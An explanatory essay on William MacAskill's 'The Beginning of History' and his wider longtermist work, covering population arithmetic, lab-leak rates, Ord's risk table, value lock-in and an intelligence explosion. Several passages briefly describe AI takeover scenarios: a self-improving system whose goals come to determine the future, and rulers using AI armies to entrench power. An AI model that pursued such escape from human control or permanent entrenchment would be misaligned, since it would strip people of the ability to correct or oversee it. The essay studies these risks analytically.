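# William MacAskill's "The Beginning of History" and the case that present choices matter enormously

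## What the essay argues and what it asks governments to do

William MacAskill's essay "The Beginning of History: Surviving the Era of Catastrophic Risk" argues that human history may have barely begun, that the technologies of the past century have made it possible to end that history, and that governments can sharply reduce the danger without giving up technological progress. The essay opens *The Age of Uncertainty* (2022), the September/October issue marking the hundredth year of the American foreign-policy magazine Foreign Affairs. It was online by 18 August, when RealClearHistory's *Is Humanity Just Beginning?* (2022) linked to it.

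MacAskill was then an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford. According to Noema's *William MacAskill*, he also co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. His book *What We Owe the Future* came out the same month as the essay. It defends longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time", as quoted by Capital Research Center. The word "longtermism" does not appear in the essay. MacAskill wrote for people who make and study foreign policy, and he mostly discusses survival, risk and cooperation between states.

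The title reverses Francis Fukuyama's phrase "end of history". In 1989 Fukuyama, an American political theorist, argued that fascism and communism had lost, that capitalism and democracy would spread, and that the countries that already had both would face little beyond technical problems and consumer demand. He found the prospect rather sad. MacAskill thinks the political questions are still wide open, and that history could now end literally, with human extinction. He calls the present a "critical juncture in the human story". This is a bolder claim than he makes in his academic paper of the same year, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2022), where he doubts that ours is the most important time.

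### A thousand future people for each one alive

"We are the ancients," MacAskill writes, and a short calculation stands behind the line. The average mammal species lasts about a million years. *Homo sapiens* has used up roughly 300,000 of them, which leaves 700,000. MacAskill then supposes that the population drops to a tenth of its present size and stays there. The essay gives no average lifespan, but seventy years is about right, and with eight billion people alive in 2022 the sum runs:

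$$\text{future births} \approx \frac{0.8 \text{ billion people} \times 700{,}000 \text{ years}}{70 \text{ years per life}} = 8 \text{ trillion}$$

The essay gives the figure as "ten trillion", so MacAskill seems to have rounded up from eight trillion, which is exactly a thousand times the number of people now living and matches the ratio in his opening paragraph. The book instead keeps the population constant. *What We Owe the Past*, a critical essay in the journal *Logos*, quotes the book's estimate of eighty trillion people to come, or ten thousand for each person alive. Shrinking the population to a tenth therefore makes the total ten times smaller and changes nothing else. In another article, MacAskill illustrates the same assumptions by asking the reader to imagine living every human life in turn, with 99.5 percent of that combined life still ahead.

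The number of future births depends almost entirely on how long humanity lasts. If it lasted only another thousand years at the reduced population, the formula would give about eleven billion births, or between one and two for each living person. If it survived until the expanding sun scorched the earth, which MacAskill puts at hundreds of millions of years, the total would be hundreds of times larger than his estimate. The average for mammal species is a weak guide, since no other mammal has built hydrogen bombs or could learn to deflect an asteroid, and MacAskill concedes that humans are not the average mammal.

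The figure of a thousand future people for each living one is also in tension with the risk estimates later in the essay. If the chance of catastrophe were one in six every century, humanity could expect to last about 600 more years. That would mean about nine future people for each living one if the population stayed at today's size. Expecting a thousand requires the risk to fall a long way and stay low. MacAskill wants governments to bring it "to near zero", so he isn't contradicting himself, but the thousand-to-one ratio describes a future in which they succeed rather than a forecast.

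MacAskill's evidence that people can be brought to care about future generations is an experiment in the Japanese town of Yahaba, where half the participants in a policy discussion put on ceremonial robes and spoke for the townspeople's grandchildren. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes how the "future" and "present" groups deliberated separately about the town in 2060 and then agreed on a joint list of measures. The present-day groups mostly wanted to fix current problems, while the imaginary grandchildren wanted to build on resources the town already had. More than half of the agreed measures came from the grandchildren. MacAskill calls their concern for the future "infectious", which may be too strong, because if both sides had proposed about as many measures, an even compromise would have given the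 grandchildren half. The experiment suggests that role-play changes what people ask of a town council, but its horizon was some forty years, so it is weak evidence that people can be brought to care about those living 100,000 years from now.

### How history could end

MacAskill argues that for most of the past, only rare natural events such as supervolcanoes and asteroid strikes could plausibly have killed everyone. He cites *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, for the claim that even on the most pessimistic assumptions, natural risks alone leave humanity an expected lifespan of at least 100,000 years, or no more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction per century. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord says the risks people posed to themselves first exceeded the natural ones with the atomic bomb.

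MacAskill uses nuclear weapons as a model for what later technologies might do. The atomic bomb was thousands of times more powerful than earlier explosives, and hydrogen bombs were thousands of times more powerful still. Few people foresaw this. Ernest Rutherford, a leading physicist, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Once the weapons existed, war could have started on purpose (American generals pressed for a first strike on China in 1958) or through a false alarm, and precautions against one danger tended to increase the other. The United States kept armed bombers in the air for eight years so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground, and five of them crashed with nuclear weapons aboard. MacAskill expects future technologies to create similar, perhaps worse, trade-offs between safety and readiness.

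His main example is the engineered pandemic. Methods from medical research could in principle produce pathogens more transmissible and lethal than any in nature, and pathogens, unlike bombs, replicate themselves. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but there are thousands of biological laboratories, dozens of them licensed to handle the most dangerous agents. The safety record is poor: anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, and the 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed around 700,000, may have begun with human experiments on an old strain.

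MacAskill says American laboratories have one accidental infection per 250 person-years of work. If the world has fifty high-security laboratories with a hundred staff each, that rate implies twenty infections a year. He concludes that if such laboratories ever start working with extinction-level pathogens, the end will be "just a matter of time".

The rate is reasonable for laboratories in general. It equals four infections per 1,000 workers a year, and ISID's *Guide to Infection Control* (2019) cites an estimate of one to five per 1,000 for the United States, though it adds that nobody knows the present incidence. But 45 percent of the infections in that guide come from clinical diagnostic laboratories, where staff often handle samples without knowing what is in them. Reported infections are rarer in high-security work. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic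 influenza viruses* reports that 10,639 Americans had approved access to the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins in 2010, and that there were eleven laboratory infections between 2004 and 2010, with no deaths and no onward transmission. If the headcount was similar throughout, that is about one infection per 6,800 person-years. At that rate, MacAskill's fifty laboratories would produce about three infections every four years instead of twenty a year. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because people under-report these accidents and not everyone with approved access works full-time at the bench.

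The difference between the two rates matters much less to MacAskill's conclusion than to the timing. If, purely for illustration, one infection in a hundred started an uncontrolled outbreak, that would happen every five years at MacAskill's rate and every 135 years at the lower rate. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories before. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than fifty documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens from 1975 to 2016, including laboratory-associated SARS outbreaks in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, with most caused by staff making procedural errors. None of these incidents involved a pathogen that could end the species. MacAskill's argument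 depends on someone making such a pathogen, and he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### The odds from Rees and Ord

For the overall danger, MacAskill relies on two published guesses. One is from the astronomer Martin Rees, whom the essay paraphrases as writing in 2003 that humanity's odds of surviving the century were "no better than 50-50". Rees's claim was weaker than that. Tickell's *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review of Rees's book, quotes him giving those odds for "our present civilisation on earth", which could fall and still leave a great many survivors. Grayling, another reviewer, took him to mean the chance of getting through the century without at least one major catastrophe.

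Ord's estimate is one in six over the next hundred years, and it is for *existential catastrophe*, which he defines as the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Extinction would count. So would a collapse from which nobody could ever recover, or a permanent dystopia, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains. That commentary also sets out most of the components:

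| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |

These estimates are one person's careful judgments, and Ord warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Fodor (2020) points out in *Critical Review of The Precipice* that AI accounts for about ten of the total's seventeen percentage points and engineered pandemics for about three. He also quotes Ord's remark that the total is very sensitive to the top few risks, "which are among the least well understood". In a 2024 talk, Ord said he thought nuclear risk had gone up since he wrote the book and climate risk had gone down, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI. He said none of the numbers had "moved that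 far".

If either Rees or Ord is right, MacAskill writes, the most likely way for an American born today to die young is in a catastrophe that ends civilization. Rees's odds can't support that inference, for the reason just given, but Ord's might. His one-in-six risk, spread evenly over a century, comes to about 7 percent in the first forty years of life, while at recent death rates roughly 4 percent of Americans die before forty from all ordinary causes together. So the inference holds if most existential catastrophes would kill people, though some of those Ord counts, such as a stable global tyranny, might leave them alive for decades. Without AI, the 7 percent drops to about 3, part of it again not lethal, and ordinary accidents might be as likely to kill someone young.

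The essay gives AI oddly little space, given that Ord rates it three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. It covers pandemics in four consecutive paragraphs, with mechanisms, cases and a rate, but mentions AI only in scattered sentences and never explains how a system might escape control or why that would be fatal. The date may partly explain this, since the essay appeared about three months before ChatGPT. Biology also has a record of accidents that foreign-policy readers can check, and AI had little comparable in 2022. Still, the essay doesn't explain why the total risk estimate is as high as one in six.

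The sentence about dying young also appeals to the interests of people now alive, which requires no view about trillions of descendants. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should base catastrophe policy on this kind of reason. They say that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on prevention, whereas the argument from future generations would require extreme sacrifices that no democracy could ask of its citizens. MacAskill uses both arguments and doesn't say how much of his programme depends on each.

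### Why states leave the danger in place

MacAskill uses economics to explain why governments haven't dealt with a danger this large. A country that permits risky biological research gets the patents and the prestige, while a pathogen that leaks out of its laboratories harms everyone. Economists call harm to people outside the decision a negative externality. Safety measures, such as an early-warning system for new diseases, benefit every country, including those that didn't help pay for them, so each country has a reason to wait for the others to act.

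Rivalry makes this worse, because a state that fears its neighbours may accept a risk to the whole world in exchange for an advantage over them. The great powers might also go to war. MacAskill rejects the view, which he associates with the psychologist Steven Pinker, that war between states is dying out. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller and others found that the severity of wars seems to follow a power law, a distribution in which most events are small but enormous ones are far more common than under a bell curve. Under such a distribution, a few peaceful decades are weak evidence that war is declining. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another century before it counted as significant evidence of a lasting decline.

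MacAskill opposes halting innovation to avoid dangerous inventions. He attributes that proposal to the "degrowth" movement, which blames economic growth and technological progress for environmental destruction and many other problems. He thinks a halt is unrealistic because even if every country stopped together, one would eventually start again. He also thinks it is undesirable because new technology can protect people from existing dangers. Better early-warning systems, or a way to grow food without sunlight after a nuclear war, would make people who already live with nuclear weapons safer. A species that stopped learning would also eventually face an asteroid it could not deflect.

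His alternative is *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. His Foreign Affairs essay contains two versions of the idea. Near the start, he wants governments to rein in hazardous work, such as biological research that others could turn into weapons, and to fund protective work. Later he asks only that the protective technologies come first if nobody can prevent the destructive ones. His own objection to a general halt, that somebody will defect, applies just as well to a halt on one kind of virology, but not to building better detectors. Speeding up protective technologies can work even if one country does it alone, while restricting dangerous ones probably needs an agreement.

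### The proposals

MacAskill suggests that states agree to renounce especially dangerous technologies or, failing that, form what the economist William Nordhaus calls a "club". Club members provide a public good together. To make joining the better choice, they give each other benefits and impose penalties such as tariffs on countries that stay out. A club could form around safety standards for AI or a moratorium on risky biological research. MacAskill admits that great-power competition makes such cooperation doubtful, and he doesn't explain who would levy tariffs on China or the United States.

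MacAskill closely examines only one treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and storage of biological weapons. It has no way to verify that members comply, its budget is smaller than the Met Gala's, and some members don't pay their dues. He doesn't draft a reform, but his criticisms imply fairly clearly that the treaty needs inspections and more money.

MacAskill says that work on making AI systems safe and reliable "must be scaled up tenfold". He wants governments and private funders to support wastewater sequencing, in which laboratories read all the genetic material in a sewage sample. This can reveal a new disease while it is still containable. He also wants them to pay for better protective equipment and for far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that could kill airborne germs in any building. Finally, he calls for more forecasting and intelligence work on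 large-scale risks.

The essay makes two factual errors, neither of which affects its argument. MacAskill calls far-UVC an "ionizing" radiation process, but ultraviolet light in that band carries too little energy to ionize atoms. Ord describes it as a possible way to kill germs without harming skin or eyes. MacAskill also complains that most American biodefense money goes on "chemical weapons such as anthrax", but anthrax is a bacterial disease, and a few pages earlier he describes it leaking from a biological weapons plant.

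To show that prevention can work, MacAskill cites Operation Warp Speed, the $18 billion American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines, and NASA's Spaceguard survey. For under $5 million a year between 1998 and 2010, Spaceguard tracked more than 90 percent of the asteroids large enough to threaten extinction, and the best estimate of the risk of an impact fell tenfold. Spaceguard is a less helpful precedent than it looks, because astronomers discovered that the risk had always been lower than they thought and did nothing to reduce it. Ord makes the same distinction between reducing a risk and discovering that it was always lower when he discusses climate change. Nobody can expect a survey of laboratories or AI companies to be similarly reassuring, because what happens there depends on what people decide to do.

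The last proposal is to change how governments weigh regulations. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each outcome by its probability, which works badly when the outcome is extinction and nobody knows the probability. MacAskill recommends the *maximin* principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends for extreme risks. Under this principle, governments choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. MacAskill hoped the White House would adopt this "or something similar" in a revision of its regulatory review that was then under way. Allowing for an alternative is wise, since maximin doesn't help when every option could end in extinction, and MacAskill has just argued that both reckless innovation and technological stagnation could. Choosing between those two requires at least a rough judgment of probability.

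MacAskill also recognizes that governments could abuse his argument. They could use the threat of a third world war as a pretext for suppressing free speech, and easily accessible bioweapons to justify universal surveillance. AI adds a further danger, because a government with an entirely automated workforce would have little reason to treat its citizens well, and a dictator with an AI army and police force would not need to fear an uprising or a coup. (His book develops the worry that one set of values could take hold permanently, which he calls *value lock-in*.) He argues for resisting these pressures and protecting political diversity and experimentation, because later generations may find some of our practices as barbaric as we find Roman slavery. He compares this task to walking a tightrope. But a moratorium on some kinds of biology would require inspectors, and keeping the risk from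 easily accessible bioweapons near zero would require a lot of surveillance. He doesn't say how much of this a free society could accept.

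## The case that decisions made now will shape the long future

Even if trillions of people are still to come, MacAskill needs two further claims to show that what governments do this decade matters much to them. The first is that some present choices have lasting effects. Most effects fade, as when a better bridge helps a city for a century but makes no difference to anyone in the year 5000. The second is that people now have more leverage over the outcome than people later will. If later generations could secure the same benefits just as easily, little would depend on whether this one acts.

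MacAskill's fullest argument is in *What We Owe the Future*, which has three premises: future people count morally, there could be very many of them, and people alive today can make their lives better. He illustrates the first in *The Case for Longtermism*, a newspaper essay from the same month, with a hiker who leaves broken glass on a path. If the glass cuts a child, he argues, the injury is just as bad in a century as it would be next week. He adds that he had most doubted the third premise, because he couldn't see what anyone could do in practice. In *The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review of the book, Reich and Manuali call the first two premises "simple and unassailable" and say the argument gets interesting with the third.

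The first premise is more complicated when applied to extinction. The child on the path will exist whether or not the hiker picks up the glass, but extinction would prevent her from ever existing. To count the missing trillions as a loss, one has to believe that it is worse if people who would have good lives never exist. Whether that is true is a question in population ethics, and MacAskill argues in the book that it is. The Foreign Affairs essay does not address the question, although its ratio of a thousand future people for each living one would be much less persuasive without his answer.

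### Significance, persistence and contingency

To judge whether an event matters in the long run, the book multiplies three factors:

$$\text{long-term value} = \text{significance} \times \text{persistence} \times \text{contingency}$$

Significance is how much better or worse a state of affairs makes the world, on average, while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how far it depends on the event that produced it, since it might have come about anyway. Contingency rules out most candidates for shaping the long future. Suppose a scientist makes a discovery that stays useful for 10,000 years, but a rival would have made it ten years later. The scientist has given the world only ten extra years of use, a thousandth of the total. Preventing extinction can score highly on all three, provided no later catastrophe would have killed everyone anyway.

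MacAskill thinks changes in values can score highly too. He compares society to molten glass, which people can still blow into many shapes but which may soon cool and set. One of his examples is China, where rival philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, the culture had become much harder to change. He believes the whole world is now in a period like the Hundred Schools, in which many moral outlooks compete and none has yet won.

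The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on MacAskill's book, objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is. He also points out that MacAskill worries elsewhere in the book about a homogeneous global culture, which is hard to square with a world of competing outlooks. Without such a measure, the claim that society is still malleable is an impression, but the stronger arguments for a decisive period don't depend on it.

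The Foreign Affairs essay uses the book's population arithmetic and much of its material on pathogens and great-power war. It gives far less space to value lock-in, where some group or system can keep its values in control of the future indefinitely, and has only a few sentences on dictators with AI armies. The economist Robin Hanson, who agrees with most of the book, writes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that lock-in is the book's main concern, apart from the importance of the future itself. The brief treatment may have suited the essay's readers, because a foreign ministry can act against a pathogen without a theory of how values become permanent. But it means the essay develops in detail only one of the book's two ways the present could be decisive.

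### The time of perils and value lock-in

MacAskill set out both routes in his academic chapter on the "hinge of history", the claim that we live at a uniquely important time for how the rest of history goes. The phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

The first route is the *time of perils*, a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, the risk of extinction is unusually high now but will become low if humanity survives this period. Technology has given people the means to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it. Within a few centuries they may learn to do so, or they may spread to other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone.

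For the present to be decisive, the risk of catastrophe must be high now, fall later, and respond to what people do now. If the danger will be greater in 2300, the people of 2300 have more at stake in their choices. If it stays high for ever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, and averting one catastrophe only leaves people exposed to the next. As MacAskill points out, a high risk that nobody can reduce would interest historians but give nobody a reason to act. The expected fall in risk is the most disputed of the three conditions.

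Value lock-in could shape the long future without anyone dying. In the past, regimes changed because rulers died, heirs disagreed, subjects revolted and neighbours invaded. An AI system doesn't age, and its owners can copy it exactly, so a government that relied on such systems for its army and administration could avoid many of these causes of change. In the version that MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, one system improves its own intelligence over days or weeks until it surpasses all of humanity combined. Its goals, or human values if people have managed to align it with them, then determine what happens to everything humans could ever have reached. In that case, nearly everything that matters to the long future would happen within a few decades, or at most a century.

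Lock-in could also come about through an institution rather than a single machine. Schliesser quotes a paper that MacAskill cites, according to which such an institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Schliesser replies that this assumes world peace, which he finds utopian. His objection is fair for lock-in by agreement, but it doesn't apply to lock-in by conquest, and he himself observes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values came from conquest. He also denies that technology naturally makes values uniform, since the invention of writing multiplied the ideas in circulation. He is right about writing, but an automated police force, unlike a text, might be able to put down a revolt.

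### One planet, and growth that cannot last

MacAskill compares periods by their *influentialness*, meaning how much expected good a unit of resources can do if spent directly at that time rather than invested. In his chapter, he concludes that ours is probably not the most influential period, but he calls two arguments for the opposite view fairly strong.

One reason decisions made now could shape the long future is that everybody lives on a single planet, so a disaster on Earth can reach everyone. Humanity is also tiny compared with a civilization spread across many stars, so the same amount of money or effort is a much larger share of the whole. And anyone can communicate with almost anyone else almost instantly, whereas a message would take four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

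MacAskill thinks the single-planet argument should shift opinion a good deal, but he also sees limits to it. A second planet would protect people from asteroids, but the annual risk from those is already only about one in a hundred million. It would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence, and AI is the largest risk in Ord's estimate. Humanity may also stay on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even a civilization spread through the asteroid belt would be compact enough for one group to influence all of it, because light crosses the belt's whole orbit in about an hour. The argument therefore suggests that the next several thousand years are special, but it gives little reason to single out this century.

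The other argument, which MacAskill takes from Hanson and considers the strongest, concerns economic growth. The world economy now grows by about 3.5 percent a year. Suppose it grew by only 2 percent for 10,000 years. MacAskill gives just the result, but the calculation is short if the galaxy has roughly $10^{67}$ atoms:

$$\frac{1.02^{10{,}000}}{10^{67}} \approx \frac{10^{86}}{10^{67}} = 10^{19}$$

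If the world economy kept growing at today's rate for ten thousand years, every atom in the galaxy would have to support ten billion billion times today's output. Most of those atoms would also be out of reach, since even light crosses only a tenth of the galaxy in that time. Growth must therefore slow, and the present is part of a brief and unusual period. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, they are more likely to come upon one while technology is advancing quickly.

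Schliesser asks why people couldn't keep getting more value out of each atom. Perhaps they could for a long time, since a better novel needs no more paper than a worse one. But MacAskill's argument is about how fast people discover powerful technologies. If people kept writing better novels after they had run out of major inventions to discover, the unusual period would still be over.

MacAskill himself stresses that the length of the period weakens the argument. He says that anyone who gives even a 10 percent chance to the most influential time being one of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10 percent chance to it falling within the 10,000 years around now. Spread evenly, that is 0.1 percent per century, so there would have to be some other reason to single out this century. He adds that rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable, which limits how much anyone can do to help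 the distant future.

### Whether anyone can steer

MacAskill's main evidence that people can redirect history is the British campaign against slavery. He relies on the historian Christopher Brown, who argues that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, says that almost all current scholarship at least implies the same. Research in the 1970s showed that the slave economy stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century, so it did not simply collapse for lack of profit. Activists began organizing in the late 1780s, and Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

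But Reich and Manuali point out that if history could have gone differently, that may only mean that it is full of accidents, not that people can control it. Wyman-McCarthy's account gives some support to both readings. Brown emphasizes the timing, because the American Revolution had made slavery and freedom a political issue and raised doubts about how Britain ran its empire, while MacAskill emphasizes the activists' choices. The activists didn't cause the Revolution, and nobody in the 1780s could have predicted how fast their movement would spread.

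Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, adds that MacAskill gives moral persuasion too much credit for abolition. The book barely explains the Haitian revolution, and Schliesser doesn't recall any mention of the American Civil War. He also thinks MacAskill neglects institutions and the payments that bought off slaveowners. MacAskill's partial answer is that he set out to explain the surprising part of the story. Enslaved people had resisted throughout history, but it was new for a society that profited from slavery to turn against it. That justifies focusing on the Quakers as a historical question, but the focus is less helpful to a reader who wants to know how to change the world, since revolts, wars and compensation may have been just as necessary.

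Abolition still counts against the view that history is mere accident. The campaigners wanted to end the slave trade, and it ended within about twenty years. But MacAskill chose a famous success, so the case doesn't show how often such efforts succeed. It also doesn't show whether anyone at the time could have known which effort would matter.

The objection is weaker against preventing extinction. A laboratory can stop a lethal outbreak without predicting the politics of the year 3000. Unless another catastrophe kills everyone before then, people will be alive who otherwise would not be. Lock-in is similar in one respect, because whatever fixes a set of values in place also stops later events from undoing them. Choosing good values for everyone is much harder. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, another review of the book, takes its advice to be that people should keep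 society open to change and leave later generations their options. That requires less foresight than designing society's final form, but somebody would have to stop every group that tries to fix that form early.

### How MacAskill changed his mind

MacAskill has since become more willing to say that the present is special. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had lowered his estimate of extinction risk and explained why AI stood out "a bit less" to him as a pivotal technology. By 2025, in another interview there, he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He took an intelligence explosion even more seriously. In that scenario, AI capability rises very rapidly once AI can do AI research, and fast technological change follows.

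MacAskill explained the change in terms of two competing ways of forecasting. In the first, forecasters start from base rates and expect more of the same, because most periods aren't pivotal and the pace of progress has been steady for a century. In the second, they build a detailed model of what drives events and trust it even when it predicts a break with the past. In early 2020, a forecaster who understood exponential growth could see that the coronavirus outbreak, though still small, was about to change the world. He thinks the detailed models also did better on the arrival of vaccines, on solar power and on AI.

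He kept score informally and says he wishes he had done it properly. He mentions no failures, and his own chapter had warned that people who want action on extinction risk will tend to find reasons for it. The cases are also fairly similar, since infections, solar panels and computing power all come with data that forecasters can extrapolate. Success in these cases is good evidence for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but much weaker evidence about which decisions will still matter in ten thousand years. MacAskill admits that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, don't share many of his views.

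His argument from investment is better than the growth argument because it applies the reasoning of the 2 percent calculation but picks out a decade instead of ten millennia. AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If, for illustration, spending on AI began at half a percent of world output and doubled every year, it would equal all of world output in about eight years. The increase therefore has to slow, and the years before it does should bring an unusual amount of progress. The argument doesn't show that this progress will be enough to produce an intelligence explosion, and without one the decade would be special for AI but perhaps for little else.

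"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", the paper MacAskill discusses in the interview, asks what would happen if AI drove at least a century's worth of technological development in ten years. He illustrates this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The Manhattan Project starts three months before Hiroshima, the Cuban missile crisis lasts a little over a day, and nuclear close calls happen every year. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, said that with only a day or so to decide, the Americans would probably have taken much riskier action.

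The danger in the thought experiment is that some things would speed up more than others. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly, while new drugs would still need human trials, and an ideal study of diet and lifespan would still take seventy years. Governments would adopt AI more slowly than companies. People could hand many of the resulting problems to an aligned superintelligence, but MacAskill thinks some decisions will have to be made before one exists. He would prefer a slower intelligence explosion and suggests that economic growth of about 10 percent a year would be good.

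### Better futures, and when to act

MacAskill has also moved away from treating survival as the main goal. In August 2025, he and his colleagues at Forethought, a research nonprofit, published a series of essays called *Better Futures*. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) challenge Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, that people who care about the long term should concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe. They argue that the principle assumes nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. If that were true, avoiding catastrophe would be almost all that was needed.

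Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and that the futures in which it does are on average only 10 percent as good as they could be. The expected value of the future is then 8 percent of the maximum. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 90 percent would increase this to 9 percent, while making the surviving futures 20 percent as good as they could be would increase it to 16 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and improving the surviving futures may be far harder than preventing catastrophe. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe already covers the worst kinds of lock-in, such as a permanent tyranny, so the disagreement is about less extreme cases, such as a future that stays half as good as it might have been.

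*Against Maxipok* (2026), a summary of the same argument, describes two ways early choices could become permanent: governments that use advanced AI to enforce their rules, and the first settlements in space. The second complicates Parfit's hope that spreading through space would end the dangerous period, because the first settlers might set lasting rules for everyone who follows.

MacAskill gave a more immediate example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Companies already decide how their AI systems respond to political questions and moral dilemmas, and within each company only a few people are primarily responsible for those decisions. He expects such systems to advise heads of state and help run armies, and thinks today's choices could set precedents for the character of superintelligence. If he is right, a few people now have extraordinary influence, though most of them work for companies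 rather than the governments he addressed in Foreign Affairs.

Even if transformative AI may be close, preparing for the earliest possible arrival is not necessarily the best use of effort. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough Forethought research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, separates the probability of each possible arrival date from leverage, the impact a given strategy would have if that date turned out to be right. Someone deciding how to spend resources has to multiply the two. If early arrival has a 20 percent chance and effort would achieve three times as much in that case, early arrival contributes 0.6 to the total and late arrival contributes 0.8. An extra ten years would also give people time to train researchers and build institutions.

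### How quickly the effects will come

An intelligence explosion depends on AI doing AI research. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that models were already doing fairly well on benchmarks of machine-learning research, and that automating such work was "in sight". He thought this put forecasters in a far better position than they had been in 2017. But benchmarks consist of prepared tasks, and progress might speed up by less than the scores suggest if researchers still have to wait for computing power or experimental results.

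The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to come slowly even if the technology improves fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of new AI methods from their spread through the economy, which can happen only as fast as people and organizations can change.

MacAskill agrees that institutions are slow, but he thinks this makes the period more dangerous, because governments would have to deal with new technologies before they had understood the last ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will delay the effects of AI, which would give societies more time to adapt. Who is right may depend on the danger. Slow institutions offer little protection against a small group using AI to design a pathogen, because the group wouldn't have to wait for hospitals or ministries to reorganize. They may offer more protection against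 lock-in through AI-run government, because officials would first have to hand over real authority, and MacAskill himself expects governments to be among the last to do so.

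## The case that our time is probably not the decisive one

In his chapter on the hinge of history, published in the same year as the essay, MacAskill concludes that the hinge claim, that the present is the most important time ever, is "quite unlikely to be true". This doesn't flatly contradict the essay, since the present can be critical without being the most important time. But much of the essay's urgency comes from the hinge claim, and the chapter is the most careful argument against it so far.

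MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live, and suggests reading "very most influential" as the top million. Influentialness is the good that direct spending at a given time can be expected to do. It depends on knowledge as well as on what is at stake, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of finding this out, would not count as influential.

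### Spending now or investing

MacAskill chose this measure because he wants to know whether people who care about the long-term future should spend their money now or save it. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point higher than the world economy's growth rate, the fund's share of the economy also grows sevenfold. Civilization might last for billions of years, so waiting two centuries gives up almost none of the future. He therefore thinks such people should save unless today's opportunities are unusually good.

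The chance that everyone dies before the money is spent barely changes this. If the risk is one in six per century, as Ord estimates, humanity has about a 69 percent chance of lasting two centuries, so the expected size of the fund is still about 12,000 times the original. Diminishing returns matter more, because 17,000 times the money won't do 17,000 times the good if the best projects run out. A fund that matures in 2222 also can't pay for the sewage monitoring that would have caught an outbreak in 2060, so if such an outbreak could end human history, the money is worth more now.

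### The odds of being so important

MacAskill's first argument against the hinge claim starts from what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. Roughly, before looking at the evidence, you should reason as if you were a random member of everyone who ever lives. The chance that you are among the hundred funniest people in Scotland is then 100 in 5.4 million. With a hundred trillion people to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is

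$$\frac{10^6}{10^{14}} = \text{one in a hundred million}$$

MacAskill estimates that if humanity settled even a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, there would be a trillion trillion future people, and the chance would fall to one in a million trillion.

Strong enough evidence can overcome long odds, but raising a claim's probability from one in a hundred million to 10 percent takes evidence that is about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A well-run clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance provides a factor of about three, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments for the time of perils and for value lock-in are informal and mostly concern events that haven't happened, so MacAskill doesn't see how they could provide a factor of ten million.

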